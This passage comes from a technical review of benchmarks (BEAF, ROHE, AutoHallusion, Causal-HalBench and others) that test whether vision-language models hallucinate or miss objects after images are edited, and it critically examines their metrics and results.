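To find such clues, Moon and colleagues arrange the answers for each photograph in a grid. Each row is a version of the photograph, labelled with the object removed, or "none" for the original. Each column is the object in the question, and each cell shows whether the answer was right. For example, they removed the TV, laptop, keyboard, chair, mouse and mobile phone in turn from a photograph of a desk. With fourteen questions for each of the seven versions, the grid has 98 cells.

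Reading down a column shows how the answer about one object responds to the removal of others. In one photograph with a couch and a book, Shikra's answers about the book were as follows:

| Version of the image | Couch | Book | Right answer to "Is there a book?" | Shikra's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Present | Present | Yes | Yes |
| Book removed | Present | Absent | No | Yes |
| Couch removed | Absent | Present | Yes | No |

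Shikra answered "yes" whenever the couch was in the image and "no" when it wasn't, whether or not the book was there. Moon and colleagues conclude that the model associates the two objects. A co-occurrence prior would produce this pattern. Removing only the book could not have revealed the association, because a model that always answers "yes" would have made the same mistake.

This is only one photograph, and erasing something as large as a couch might have damaged the book or made it harder to recognise. BEAF also has no version with both objects removed, which would show whether the model still answers "no". The grid is therefore better for finding candidate pairs than for proving that one object causes the answer about another.

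In another photograph, removing either a vase or a book corrected most of Shikra's wrong answers. Those objects may have misled the model about the rest of the scene. Indecision counts a corrected answer about an object the edit left alone the same as a new error, so anyone investigating co-occurrence should record whether each change fixed an answer or made it wrong.

Among classes that Moon and colleagues removed at least 20 times, the 7B models most often failed to detect the absence of traffic lights, vases and remote controls. Moon and colleagues speculate that these objects are visually complex or rare in the training data. Traffic lights and remotes are also small and typical of their surroundings, so the ranking alone can't establish which explanation is right.

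Errors also became more common as the number of objects in the photograph rose, and Shikra's True Understanding fell about twice as fast as its accuracy. Moon and colleagues take this as a sign that True Understanding is the better calibrated measure. A simpler explanation is that it requires two right answers. If the chance of answering each question correctly falls from 95% to 90%, the chance of answering two independent questions correctly falls from about 90% to 81%, nearly twice as large a drop.

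### ROHE and the effect of resolution

He and colleagues tested thirteen models, released in 2023 and early 2024, on a larger set of pairs. Their benchmark, ROHE (Removed Object Hallucination Evaluation), has 5,504 pairs made from COCO's 2017 validation photographs. They removed an object only if it was the only one of its class in the photograph, then checked by hand that no visible trace remained and that a person could tell the object was absent.

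ROHE's two scores are paired accuracy and the share of objects in the original images that the model affirms. The last column below combines them to give the share of correctly affirmed objects that the model still reported after their removal.

| Model | Present objects affirmed (%) | Both images right (%) | Affirmed objects still reported after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.82 | 39.21 | 61 |
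| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 99.89 | 27.53 | 72 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 98.46 | 58.81 | 40 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98.46 | 55.89 | 43 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 95.93 | 67.13 | 30 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 95.53 | 25.78 | 73 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 99.18 | 9.25 | 91 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 94.11 | 49.58 | 47 |
| SPHINX | 98.58 | 37.59 | 62 |
| SPHINX-1k | 98.29 | 53.67 | 45 |
| Monkey-Chat | 86.01 | 68.15 | 21 |

The thirteen models answered "yes" for 86% to nearly 100% of the objects that were present, but their paired accuracy ranged from 9% to 68%. Most of them would have looked almost perfect if tested only on the original photographs.

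ROHE's results agree well with BEAF's where the two studies overlap. After objects were removed, LLaVA-1.5-13B still reported 72% of those it had affirmed in ROHE and 75% in BEAF, and InstructBLIP-13B still reported 91% and 88%. In both studies, the 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP did worse than the 7B versions. A larger language model may help in other families, since the 34B version of LLaVA-1.6 beat both smaller ones.

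Monkey-Chat and LLaVA-1.6-34B have nearly the same paired accuracy but make different errors. Monkey-Chat missed 14% of the objects in the original photographs, against 4% for LLaVA-1.6-34B, but reported fewer of them after they were removed. Monkey-Chat is therefore preferable when avoiding hallucinations matters more than avoiding omissions.

Models that process images at higher resolution did better. Paired accuracy rose from 37.59% for SPHINX to 53.67% for SPHINX-1k, its higher-resolution version, and from 39.21% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 58.81% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. The LLaVA comparison is weaker evidence for the effect of resolution because the newer version also had different training data. InstructBLIP did worst, and He and colleagues suspect the cause is its Q-Former, the module that compresses the image into a small number of tokens before the language model receives it.

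If higher resolution prevents the error, co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation, because resolution doesn't change how often keyboards appear with monitors in the training data. The learned association must then have caused the error partly because the visual evidence was poor. A model that receives only a blurred patch in front of the monitor may fill in a keyboard that it might not report given a clear view of the bare desk.

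Paired accuracy also varied widely between COCO's twelve groups of objects:

| Removed object | LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | LLaVA-1.6-7B (%) | Monkey-Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 74.57 | 88.26 | 91.20 |
| Person | 70.39 | 83.99 | 86.66 |
| Food | 53.39 | 69.23 | 75.11 |
| Vehicle | 46.84 | 64.13 | 74.16 |
| Furniture | 36.91 | 57.05 | 62.86 |
| Kitchen item | 30.26 | 49.12 | 54.68 |
| Other indoor object | 28.66 | 51.40 | 65.42 |
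| Electronic device | 26.34 | 49.46 | 66.81 |
| Sports equipment | 25.51 | 42.97 | 56.34 |
| Outdoor object | 22.79 | 55.88 | 73.53 |
| Accessory | 16.62 | 45.15 | 54.02 |
| Appliance | 12.50 | 37.88 | 55.30 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B is worst at detecting the removal of appliances such as ovens and refrigerators, and best at detecting the removal of animals. Co-occurrence would explain this, since a kitchen almost always has a refrigerator but a field need not have a cow. People fit this explanation less well. They appear in most photographs of skis, rackets and handbags, yet the models detected their absence fairly reliably. Prominence may matter as much as co-occurrence, since an animal or a person is often the main subject of a photograph and a handbag seldom is.

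The score for outdoor objects, which include traffic lights and fire hydrants, rose the most between the two LLaVA versions, from 22.79% to 55.88%. These objects are often small or distant, so the gain is consistent with the resolution explanation. Monkey-Chat's low score on kitchen items instead came mostly from omissions, as it missed 29% of these items in the original photographs.

He and colleagues attribute the errors to training that teaches models what is in an image but rarely what is missing from it. Such training would make a model too ready to say an absent object is present, whether or not the object would be expected in the scene. ROHE's questions cover only objects that were removed, so its scores alone cannot show whether errors come from this general tendency or from a co-occurrence prior. He and colleagues also propose a training method, oDPO, to correct the gap in training.

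### Removed objects in free descriptions

A model can also mention a removed object without being asked about it. Moon and colleagues gave models the prompt "Describe this image" before and after their edits. All the VLMs they compared mentioned the people in the background of one photograph, and still did after the people were erased. When the traffic lights were removed from a picture of a streetcar, three of four open models described traffic lights anyway. GPT-4, included for reference, mentioned them only in the original.

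The models ranked differently on descriptions than on the yes-or-no test. InstructBLIP-13B did worst on both, with hallucinated objects in 81.1% of its descriptions of BEAF images. Shikra had by far the highest True Understanding on the yes-or-no test, but it hallucinated objects in 77.0% of its descriptions, more than LLaVA-1.5-7B (73.9%) or InstructBLIP-7B (67.5%). These figures cover descriptions with any hallucinated object, not only a removed one, so they don't show how often the models mentioned removed objects.

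Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, measured that directly. Their paper, from February 2026, calls the error scene-conditioned hallucination, meaning that the remaining scene leads a model to report an object that usually belongs there. They made their test images as follows:

1. Use GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a text label, to locate objects of COCO's 80 classes in a photograph.
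2. Mask all objects of one class, run the detector again and repeat until it finds no more of them.
3. Ask a VLM to describe the masked image in detail ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
4. Keep the image for that model if at least five of the ten descriptions mention the masked object.
5. Build the final test from images that passed step 4 for every model in a group of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL models.

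About 800 images remained. The masked object was most often a sink in bathrooms, a boat at the waterfront, and a train on railways. The test measures how often a model mentions the masked object when describing the image, and how often it answers "yes" when asked whether any such object is visible.

The rates are not comparable with those from BEAF or ROHE, because Yang and colleagues chose the images for being misleading. The edits also differ. An inpainted desk shows bare wood where the keyboard was, which is evidence that there is no keyboard. A mask hides that part of the image, so a person might reasonably guess what lies behind it, though describing the object as visible is still an error.

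Yang and colleagues also used images of this kind for training. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one. Here the two responses begin with the same text and differ in the next sentence, which in the worse response mentions an object that GroundingDINO does not detect in the image. The training images came from different photographs than the test images.

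| Model | "Yes" to masked object, original model (%) | "Yes", after training (%) | Object described, original model (%) | Object described, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2 | 28.1 | 68.6 | 18.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.5 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 4.1 | 4.7 | 59.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.5 | 9.0 | 58.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.6 | 2.2 | 47.0 | 17.4 |

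Polling questions alone may miss hallucinations that appear in a model's descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, released in early 2025, wrongly affirmed the masked object in only 3.6% of cases when asked directly, but mentioned it in 47.0% of its descriptions. The selection in step 4 inflates the second figure, since Yang and colleagues kept only images that led to such descriptions, but it doesn't explain why the model nearly always denied the object when asked. On POPE, by contrast, Li and colleagues had found close agreement between InstructBLIP's captions and its polling answers.

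Yang and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over a long description because each word depends on the words before it. Once a model has written that a man is standing in a bathroom, that text makes it more likely to mention a sink. A direct question, especially one that asks what is "visible", may instead focus the model on the relevant part of the image. LLaVA-1.5-13B is an exception, as it erred about equally often in both tasks.

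Training more than halved the errors in every model's descriptions, but its effect on yes-or-no answers was uneven, and Qwen2-VL-2B got slightly worse. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, an earlier method called Re-Align cut the rate of false "yes" answers to 39.4%, compared with 43.8% for Yang and colleagues' method.

About three-fifths of the improvement came from training on masked images in general, and the rest from choosing images where the model expected the masked object. In a comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Yang and colleagues masked objects at random and left the rest of the method unchanged. After this training, the model described the masked object in 37.2% of cases, down from 68.6% without training. Choosing images that had misled the model lowered the rate further, to 18.8%.

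The model also improved on ordinary photographs, which suggests that it had not merely learned to recognise masks. On Object HalBench, which tests image descriptions, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions containing a hallucinated object fell from 52.7% to 4.0%, while its VQA v2 accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.8%. Some of the drop in hallucinations could come from the model mentioning fewer objects, which gives it fewer chances to invent one.

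### Erased relations and newer models

*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, May 2026) tested more recent models, including Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5. All the models in the paper have openly available weights. None of the four studies measures yes-or-no answers about removed objects in the leading closed models of 2026, so their error rates are not estimates for those models.

One of ReactBench's four tasks, Relational Erasure, concerns co-occurrence. Zhou and colleagues looked for pairs of objects that photographs often show in a particular relation, such as wheels under a skateboard or mustard on a hot dog. An image-editing model then erased one of the two, and people checked the results. The task has 1,595 edited images with twelve questions each, in yes-or-no, multiple-choice and short-answer form. The questions come in four styles:

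| Style | Example for a hot dog without mustard | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Is there a line of mustard on the hot dog? | 57.8 |
| Guided by common sense | Hot dogs often have mustard. Is there a line of mustard on this one? | 69.3 |
| Based on a false premise | What is the texture of the mustard on the hot dog? | 55.6 |
| Absurd contrast | Is there mustard on the hot dog, or a bicycle? | 31.6 |

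Accuracy was highest with the reminder about common sense, which Zhou and colleagues had expected to mislead the models. They suggest that it makes the models more careful. The absurd contrast was the most difficult, but its low score may be a poor measure of vision, because the wording implies that one of the two things is there and a model may choose the less ridiculous one. Averages over all four styles therefore mix the effects of co-occurrence and question wording.

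The scores also cover only questions about the edited image, so they are not paired accuracies. A model that often says objects are absent would do well on the plain yes-or-no questions, and the score would not show that it also misses objects that are present.

Zhou and colleagues compared direct answers with answers that followed step-by-step reasoning. These are the overall accuracies on Relational Erasure for some of the models:

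| Model | Direct answer (%) | After reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | – | 60.7 |
| MiMO-VL-7B | – | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.6 | 47.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 29.3 | 43.8 |

Reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Of the eleven models that Zhou and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, six became less accurate with it and five more accurate. The largest gain by far was in LLaVA-1.6-7B, the weakest of the eleven. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which its developers trained to reason before it answers, scored lower than its Instruct counterpart did when answering directly. Newer models weren't always better either, as Qwen3.5-27B scored well below Qwen3-VL-32B.

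Reasoning also increased errors on the yes-or-no question with a reminder about common sense, which is close to ordinary polling. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct got 9.8% of these wrong when it answered directly and 19.7% after reasoning. For Qwen3.5-27B, the error rate rose from 22.2% to 33.2%. A model that writes out its reasoning starts with a description, so it may run into the problem that Yang and colleagues found in long descriptions. Zhou and colleagues also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which may have contributed by cutting off some chains of reasoning before they reached an answer.

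The written reasoning gave Zhou and colleagues material for a closer look at the errors. They had a language model sort the wrong answers into three sub-causes:

- In part-whole completion, a visible object leads the model to add a missing part, such as the wheels of a skateboard. This accounted for 26.9% of the errors.
- In activity-entity completion, an action suggests something that usually takes part in it. Given a boy playing baseball with an empty glove, one model described a ball inside it. This accounted for 33.2%.
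- In scene-object association, the setting suggests the object, as when a model reported a laptop on an office desk that had none. This accounted for 34.8%.

The remaining 5.1% fitted none of these categories. These shares cannot show that co-occurrence caused 95% of the errors, because the sorting model's instructions already stated that it had. The sorting model had to treat any visual evidence in the reasoning as invented and decide only which kind of expectation was responsible. If a model had misread a shadow under the skateboard as wheels, the sorting model would probably have classed the error as part-whole completion.

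The differences between models may be more useful, since the same instructions applied to all of them. Scene-object association accounted for 61% of LLaVA-OV-7B's errors but only 22% of Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking's. For the Qwen model, part-whole completion was the most common error, at 44%. If the sorting is roughly right, a test that only removes typical objects from rooms and streets would miss many of the newer model's errors. The errors about missing parts in *MissingBench-Verified* also suggest this.

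## Inserting or replacing an object and asking about its usual companions

BEAF and ROHE remove an object from a photograph, and the key question is whether the model still says the object is there. A false "yes" may come from a co-occurrence prior or from traces that the edit left behind. Adding an object avoids this problem. If an editor pastes a monitor onto an empty desk and asks the model whether there is a keyboard, a "yes" can't come from traces of a keyboard, because the picture never contained one.

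### The error each edit can reveal

| Edit | Question | Right answer, before → after | Error that a co-occurrence prior would cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a monitor on an empty desk | Is there a keyboard? | No → no | "Yes" after the edit (hallucination) |
| Insert a cooking pot in an office | Is there a cooking pot? | No → yes | "No" after the edit (omission) |
| Replace a skier with a bear | Are there skis? | Yes → yes | "No" after the edit (omission) |
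| Replace a skier with a bear | Is there a bear? | No → yes | "No" after the edit (omission) |
| Replace a skier with a bear | Is there a snowboard? | No → no | "Yes" before the edit (hallucination) |

In the last row, the error occurs on the original photograph. The skier makes a snowboard seem likely, and replacing the skier with a bear should make it seem less likely.

A model that answers "no" to every question would miss the pot, the skis and the bear but make no error on the keyboard or the snowboard. Results therefore need separate columns for missed objects and hallucinated ones, since failing to notice a pot in an office is not evidence that a model hallucinates keyboards.

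An inserted object can also suggest a whole setting, such as an office, which in turn suggests a keyboard. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) studies this kind of inference by removing the scene and examining what a model can deduce about it from a single object.

### How AutoHallusion chooses its objects

AutoHallusion, the system that Wu and colleagues built in 2024, inserts foreign objects, inserts one object of a usual pair, and removes expected objects. It chooses the objects by first questioning the model without an image:

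1. Give the model the name of a scene, such as "office", and ask what the scene contains.
2. Generate a picture of that scene with DALL-E 3, or use a COCO photograph instead. A detector, OWL-ViT, then confirms which objects are visible. These are the context objects.
3. Tell the model in text that one context object is present, and ask whether some other object is there too.
4. Repeat this for other context objects and candidates, and choose the candidate that best suits the planned edit.
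5. Edit the picture and ask the model about it.

The text in step 3 may not mention the candidate itself, since that would give the answer away.

For the choice in step 4, let d(c, q) be the distance between two statements: the model's answer about candidate q when it knows only that c is present, and the statement that q is present. The distance is small when the model expects q to accompany c. Wu and colleagues call the second statement the ground truth, but their formulas pick the intended objects only if it always means "present", even for an object that the edit will remove. The three choices are then:

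- **Foreign object to insert:** q* = arg max over q of Σ d(c, q), summed over all context objects c. This is the candidate that the model least expects in the scene as a whole.
- **Missing partner to ask about:** q* = arg min over q of the smallest d(c, q) for any c. This is the candidate with the strongest tie to a single object.
- **Object to remove:** q* = arg min over q of Σ d(c, q). This is the object that the model most expects in the scene as a whole.

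A small example with made-up distances, from 0 for a confident "yes" to 1 for a confident "no", shows how the formulas differ:

| Candidate | Given a monitor | Given a desk | Given a coffee maker | Sum | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Coffee beans | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.85 | 0.05 |
| Cooking pot | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.50 | 0.70 |

The cooking pot has the largest sum, so it is the foreign object to insert. The keyboard has the smallest sum and is the object to remove. Coffee beans have the smallest single distance, so AutoHallusion would insert a coffee maker and ask about the beans.

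This procedure finds expectations that the model can express in words, but it may miss associations that the image encoder learned from photographs. The test also varies by model, because the objects depend on each model's answers.

Wu and colleagues want the model's answer with the image to be wrong and close to its answer from text alone. Closeness matters because a wrong answer that differs from the text-only answer is poor evidence of a prior. However, their success rates count wrong answers whether or not they are close to the text-only answer.

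### Success rates by strategy

AutoHallusion reports success rates of 97.7% on generated scenes and 98.7% on COCO photographs. These rates are high partly because a case counts as a success if the model answers any of several questions wrongly or gives two conflicting answers. The questions also cover where objects are, such as whether the pot is to the left of the monitor. The table gives the overall success rate on generated scenes, followed by the rate of wrong answers about whether an object exists.

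| Model | Foreign object inserted: any failure (%) | Existence errors (%) | One of a pair inserted: any failure (%) | Existence errors (%) | Expected object removed: any failure (%) | Existence errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V-Turbo | 96.0 | 62.0 | 99.5 | 60.5 | 93.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 97.0 | 75.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 77.0 |
| Claude 3 | 97.4 | 81.5 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 99.0 | 92.0 |
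| LLaVA-1.5 | 97.7 | 87.4 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.1 | 71.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 98.1 | 89.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 72.7 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models handle missing objects better than inserted ones. The overall rates support this for most of the models, but GPT-4V-Turbo and Claude 3 made more existence errors after a removal than after either kind of insertion. GPT-4V-Turbo looks more robust to removals mainly because it gave conflicting answers about existence less often, in 46.0% of removal cases compared with 88.5% of cases with a foreign object.

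According to AutoHallusion's appendix, the existence errors for paired insertion come from questions about the inserted object, such as the coffee maker, so they don't show how often models invented the missing partner, such as the beans. Questions about the partner are in a separate category, "correlation", which has no column of its own in the results. AutoHallusion's design is therefore suited to testing for hallucinated companions, but the paper doesn't report how often they occurred.

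Its questions about the missing partner come in three forms. One asks only whether there are coffee beans, one mentions the coffee maker before asking, and one gives the model's own caption of the image before asking. Only the plain question tests the effect of the picture alone, since the other two add text that could lead the model to answer "yes". Researchers would also need to ask about the beans before inserting the coffee maker, because a model that already reported them would not be responding to the insertion.

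Wu and colleagues also tested all five models on one shared set of images, built from GPT-4V-Turbo's expectations. With paired insertion, Gemini's existence errors fell from 99.5% to 67.0%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 98.4% to 64.1%. They conclude that a model makes more errors on images built from its own expectations than on images built from another model's. But they also write that errors rose on questions about the missing partner. If a model's own expectations were the main cause, those errors should have fallen too.

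Wu and colleagues checked the generated cases by hand and turned some of them into a fixed benchmark. GPT-4V-Turbo correctly answered 68.3% of the benchmark's existence questions on generated scenes and 71.5% on photographs. This is much better than the near-total failure implied by the headline rates, even though the cases came from attempts to mislead models.

### Scene fit and size

Wu and colleagues ran two further experiments on GPT-4V-Turbo that come closer to isolating the effect of expectation. Both used scenes 1,024 pixels wide. In one, they kept the inserted objects at 200 pixels wide and varied how well they fitted the scene. In the other, they inserted only foreign objects and varied their size.

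| Inserted object | Width (pixels) | Existence errors (%) | Conflicting answers about existence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the scene | 200 | 27.5 | 85.5 |
| Chosen at random | 200 | 50.5 | 89.0 |
| Foreign to the scene | 200 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| Foreign to the scene | 100 | 78.5 | 96.0 |
| Foreign to the scene | 300 | 54.0 | 80.5 |
| Foreign to the scene | 400 | 43.5 | 74.0 |

Existence errors were more than twice as common for objects foreign to the scene as for objects that fitted it. A co-occurrence prior predicts this, but other factors may have contributed. The two groups contained different objects, some of which may have been harder to recognise. A scene may also already contain the kind of object that fits it. If a stapler is pasted into an office that already has one, the model can correctly answer "yes" without noticing the pasted one.

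Contradictions were about as common whether or not the object fit the scene. GPT-4V-Turbo contradicted itself in 85.5% of cases even when the object belonged there, so a contradiction doesn't show that the object was unexpected. A test of co-occurrence should leave contradictions out of its score.

Quadrupling the width of a foreign object lowered existence errors by 35 points, about as much as choosing an object that fitted the scene (34.5 points). The model still missed foreign objects 400 pixels wide more often than fitting objects 200 pixels wide. Poor visibility therefore doesn't explain all the errors, unless the fitting objects were easier to recognise or already in the scene.

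*ORIC* found a similar pattern in unedited COCO photographs with newer models. For its questions about present objects, GPT-5 received a list of the larger objects in a photograph and selected smaller ones that it rated as unlikely to appear beside them. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 96.4% of the large objects in POPE but 85.2% of those in ORIC. For small objects, the figures were 80.0% and 70.0%. GPT-5 itself scored 10 to 17 percentage points lower on ORIC's present objects than on POPE's at each size. These comparisons control for size only roughly, because the size groups (large, medium and small) are broad and the two tests ask about different objects.

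### Replacing a skier with a bear

Causal-HalBench, by Xu and colleagues, replaces an object in an image with one that seldom appears in that kind of scene. Its causal diagram has arrows from the image X and the question Q to the answer Y. The co-occurrence pattern C is a confounder with arrows to both X and Y, which creates the back-door path X ← C → Y.

Replacing an object is an intervention on X, written do(X = x_cf), where x_cf is the counterfactual image. Someone has now set the contents of the picture by hand, so they no longer follow the usual pattern, and the arrow from C to X disappears. The model keeps its learned expectations, which now disagree with the picture. Xu and colleagues measure the result as an average causal effect, where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

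ACE = E[Y | do(X = X_cf), Q] − E[Y | X, Q]

In practice, this is the accuracy on edited images minus the accuracy on the originals. It measures the effect of the whole edit, including any damage to nearby objects, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of interference.

Each edit involves a target object, a context object and a replacement. For a photograph of a skier with a backpack, the steps are:

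1. **Choose the target.** Each annotated object takes a turn. Here it is the person.
2. **Choose the context object.** A random draw favours objects that often appear with the target. The backpack has a 59% chance and the skis have 41%. Here the draw picks the skis.
3. **Choose the replacement.** The candidates are the objects that appear least often with skis. Google's Gemini picks the one that would best fit visually in the person's place, a bear.
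4. **Describe the new picture.** Gemini describes the original and then rewrites the description with a bear on skis.
5. **Make the edit.** A segmentation model outlines the person, the outline grows slightly, and an inpainting model called FLUX fills it according to the description.

After discarding poor edits by hand, Xu and colleagues had 1,387 edited images from 757 COCO photographs, with 9,709 questions. They ask about the skis and two absent objects that often appear with a person, such as a snowboard, before and after the edit, but they ask about the bear only afterwards. They don't ask whether the person is still there, although that question would have added a removal test without requiring more images.

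The three measures are:

- **Context accuracy change (CAC)** = accuracy on the skis before − accuracy on the skis after
- **Absent-object accuracy change (AAC)** = accuracy on the snowboard after − accuracy on the snowboard before
- **Counterfactual object hallucination rate (CHR)** = 1 − accuracy on the bear

The last measure's name is misleading, because a model that overlooks a bear in the picture has made an omission. The measure therefore appears in the table as "replacement missed".

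| Model | Context object affirmed, before → after (%) | Fall (CAC) | Absent companion denied, before → after (%) | Rise (AAC) | Replacement missed (CHR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 90.9 → 86.4 | 4.5 | 81.1 → 82.2 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.8 → 79.2 | 3.6 | 94.8 → 95.0 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0 → 85.6 | 5.4 | 75.2 → 85.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 89.8 → 86.6 | 3.2 | 78.1 → 80.9 | 2.8 | 14.9 |
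| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9 → 86.1 | 2.8 | 72.4 → 79.5 | 7.1 | 29.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 81.8 → 77.9 | 3.8 | 93.7 → 94.0 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0 → 68.2 | 1.8 | 97.6 → 98.1 | 0.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 → 75.5 | 3.6 | 91.0 → 92.5 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 → 73.8 | 8.1 | 87.4 → 87.7 | 0.3 | 21.4 |

Xu and colleagues call the falls in the third column high, but they are small compared with the results for removed objects. The largest was Gemini 1.5 Pro's, at 8.1 points on objects that were still in the picture. Damage from the edit may explain some of that fall. For example, skis touch the skier's feet, so an enlarged outline of the skier could easily include part of the skis.

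In seven of the nine models, false "yes" answers about absent companions fell by only about a fifth or less. A rise of 0.2 points is about six of 2,774 answers, which could be chance. The exceptions are Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5. Kimi-VL wrongly affirmed 24.8% of the absent companions in the original photographs and 14.6% once the target was gone, a drop of about two-fifths. Co-occurrence could still have caused the remaining hallucinations, because the snow and the skis still suggest a snowboard when a bear is wearing the skis.

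Both measures could also rise without any co-occurrence prior if strange or slightly damaged pictures simply make models more inclined to answer "no". Answering "no" lowers accuracy on the skis question and raises it on the snowboard question. Asking about an unrelated absent object, such as a toaster, would help distinguish the two explanations. If false "yes" answers about toasters fell as much as those about snowboards, the change would have little to do with skiers. A control edit would also help.

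Causal-HalBench also ranks models differently from POPE. InternVL2.5 has the highest POPE accuracy of the seven open models (88.7%) and the lowest accuracy on Causal-HalBench (78.8%).

Xu and colleagues also asked these seven models to describe each image briefly. All seven hallucinated more often on edited images than on the dataset as a whole. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, included a hallucinated object in 54.7% of its descriptions of edited images and 44.1% of its descriptions overall. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to co-occurrence, but an inpainting model may also add small details that the labels don't list, and a description that accurately mentioned them would count as wrong.

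### Are newer models more susceptible?

In Xu and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-VL (2025) is less affected by co-occurrence than LLaVA-NeXT (2024). Its context effect is the smallest of all nine models, at 1.8 points against 4.5 for LLaVA-NeXT, and its change for absent companions is also smaller (0.5 against 1.1). Xu and colleagues nevertheless use these two models as their example when they suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to co-occurrence than older ones, which they attribute to larger training sets.

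Qwen2.5-VL does worse than LLaVA-NeXT only on the replacement objects, missing 27.3% of them compared with 6.8%. But it also missed 30.0% of the ordinary context objects in the unedited photographs, compared with 9.1% for LLaVA-NeXT. It answers "no" more often in general, and it missed replacement objects, such as a bear on skis, no more often than ordinary context objects, such as skis under a person. Its low rate of false "yes" answers about absent companions (2.4% before the edit) is consistent with this tendency.

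The results for the other models don't support the claim either. Kimi-VL, MiniCPM-o and Qwen2.5-VL, the three with technical reports from 2025, had context effects of 5.4, 3.2 and 1.8 points, compared with 2.8 to 8.1 points for the six older models. Kimi-VL had the largest change for absent companions and Qwen2.5-VL had one of the smallest.

Six of the nine models missed the replacement less often than they missed the context object in the original photograph. One reason may be size, since a bear that takes a skier's place is larger than a pair of skis. InternVL2.5 is the clearest exception, missing 11.1% of the context objects and 29.3% of the replacements. It may have missed more replacements because they were unexpected in the scene, or it may have more trouble recognising generated objects. The miss rate for replacements needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the miss rate for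 the same bear in a forest.

The results of *ORIC* extend to later models. It asks about 1,000 unexpected objects that are present and 1,000 expected ones that are absent:

| Model | Unexpected present objects missed (%) | Expected absent objects affirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5 | 15.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5 | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 18.5 | 32.4 |
| VILA-1.5-13B | 58.7 | 16.6 |
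| GLM-4V-9B | 61.8 | 8.4 |

The first three models are from 2025 and the others from 2024. The newer models hallucinate less and omit more than LLaVA-1.6, but VILA-1.5 and GLM-4V omit far more than any of them. Age alone therefore predicts little. Much of the difference comes from a model's general tendency to answer "yes", so a single "susceptibility" score can be misleading.

### Asking for a region instead of a word

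Some VLMs answer by marking pixels. When asked for "the red apple on the table", a segmentation model returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to the apple. If there is no apple, the mask should be empty. Li, Juvekar and colleagues tested such models in *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (2025) with HalluSegBench, a set of 3,673 image pairs covering 816 kinds of object. In each pair, an image generator replaces one object with a similar one, such as a blue bus with a yellow taxi. Some requests name the object, and others describe its use, as in "item used for watering plants".

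Each pair gives four tests. The model should mark the bus in the original image and the taxi in the edited one. It should mark nothing when asked for the taxi in the original or the bus in the edited image. The last test is the same as asking about a removed object, except that another object has taken its place.

Overlap scores are of little use when the right mask is empty, since any marked pixel gives zero. HalluSegBench therefore uses a confusion mask score:

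CMS = (α|C| + |N|) ÷ (α|M|)

Here M is the mask of the object in the image, C is the part of the wrong mask that falls on that object, and N is the part that falls elsewhere. The weight α is 3, so a wrongly marked pixel on the object counts three times as much as one elsewhere. Suppose the taxi covers 1,000 pixels, and a model asked to mark the bus instead marks 600 of those pixels and 300 pixels of road. Its score is (3 × 600 + 300) ÷ 3,000 = 0.70. An empty mask scores 0, which is best, and marking exactly the taxi scores 1.

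| Model | Asked for the taxi in the original (CMS) | Asked for the bus in the edited image (CMS) |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| LISA-13B | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| PixelLM-7B | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| PixelLM-13B | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| GLaMM-7B | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Seg-Zero | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| SESAME-7B | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| RobustSeg | 0.11 | 0.40 |

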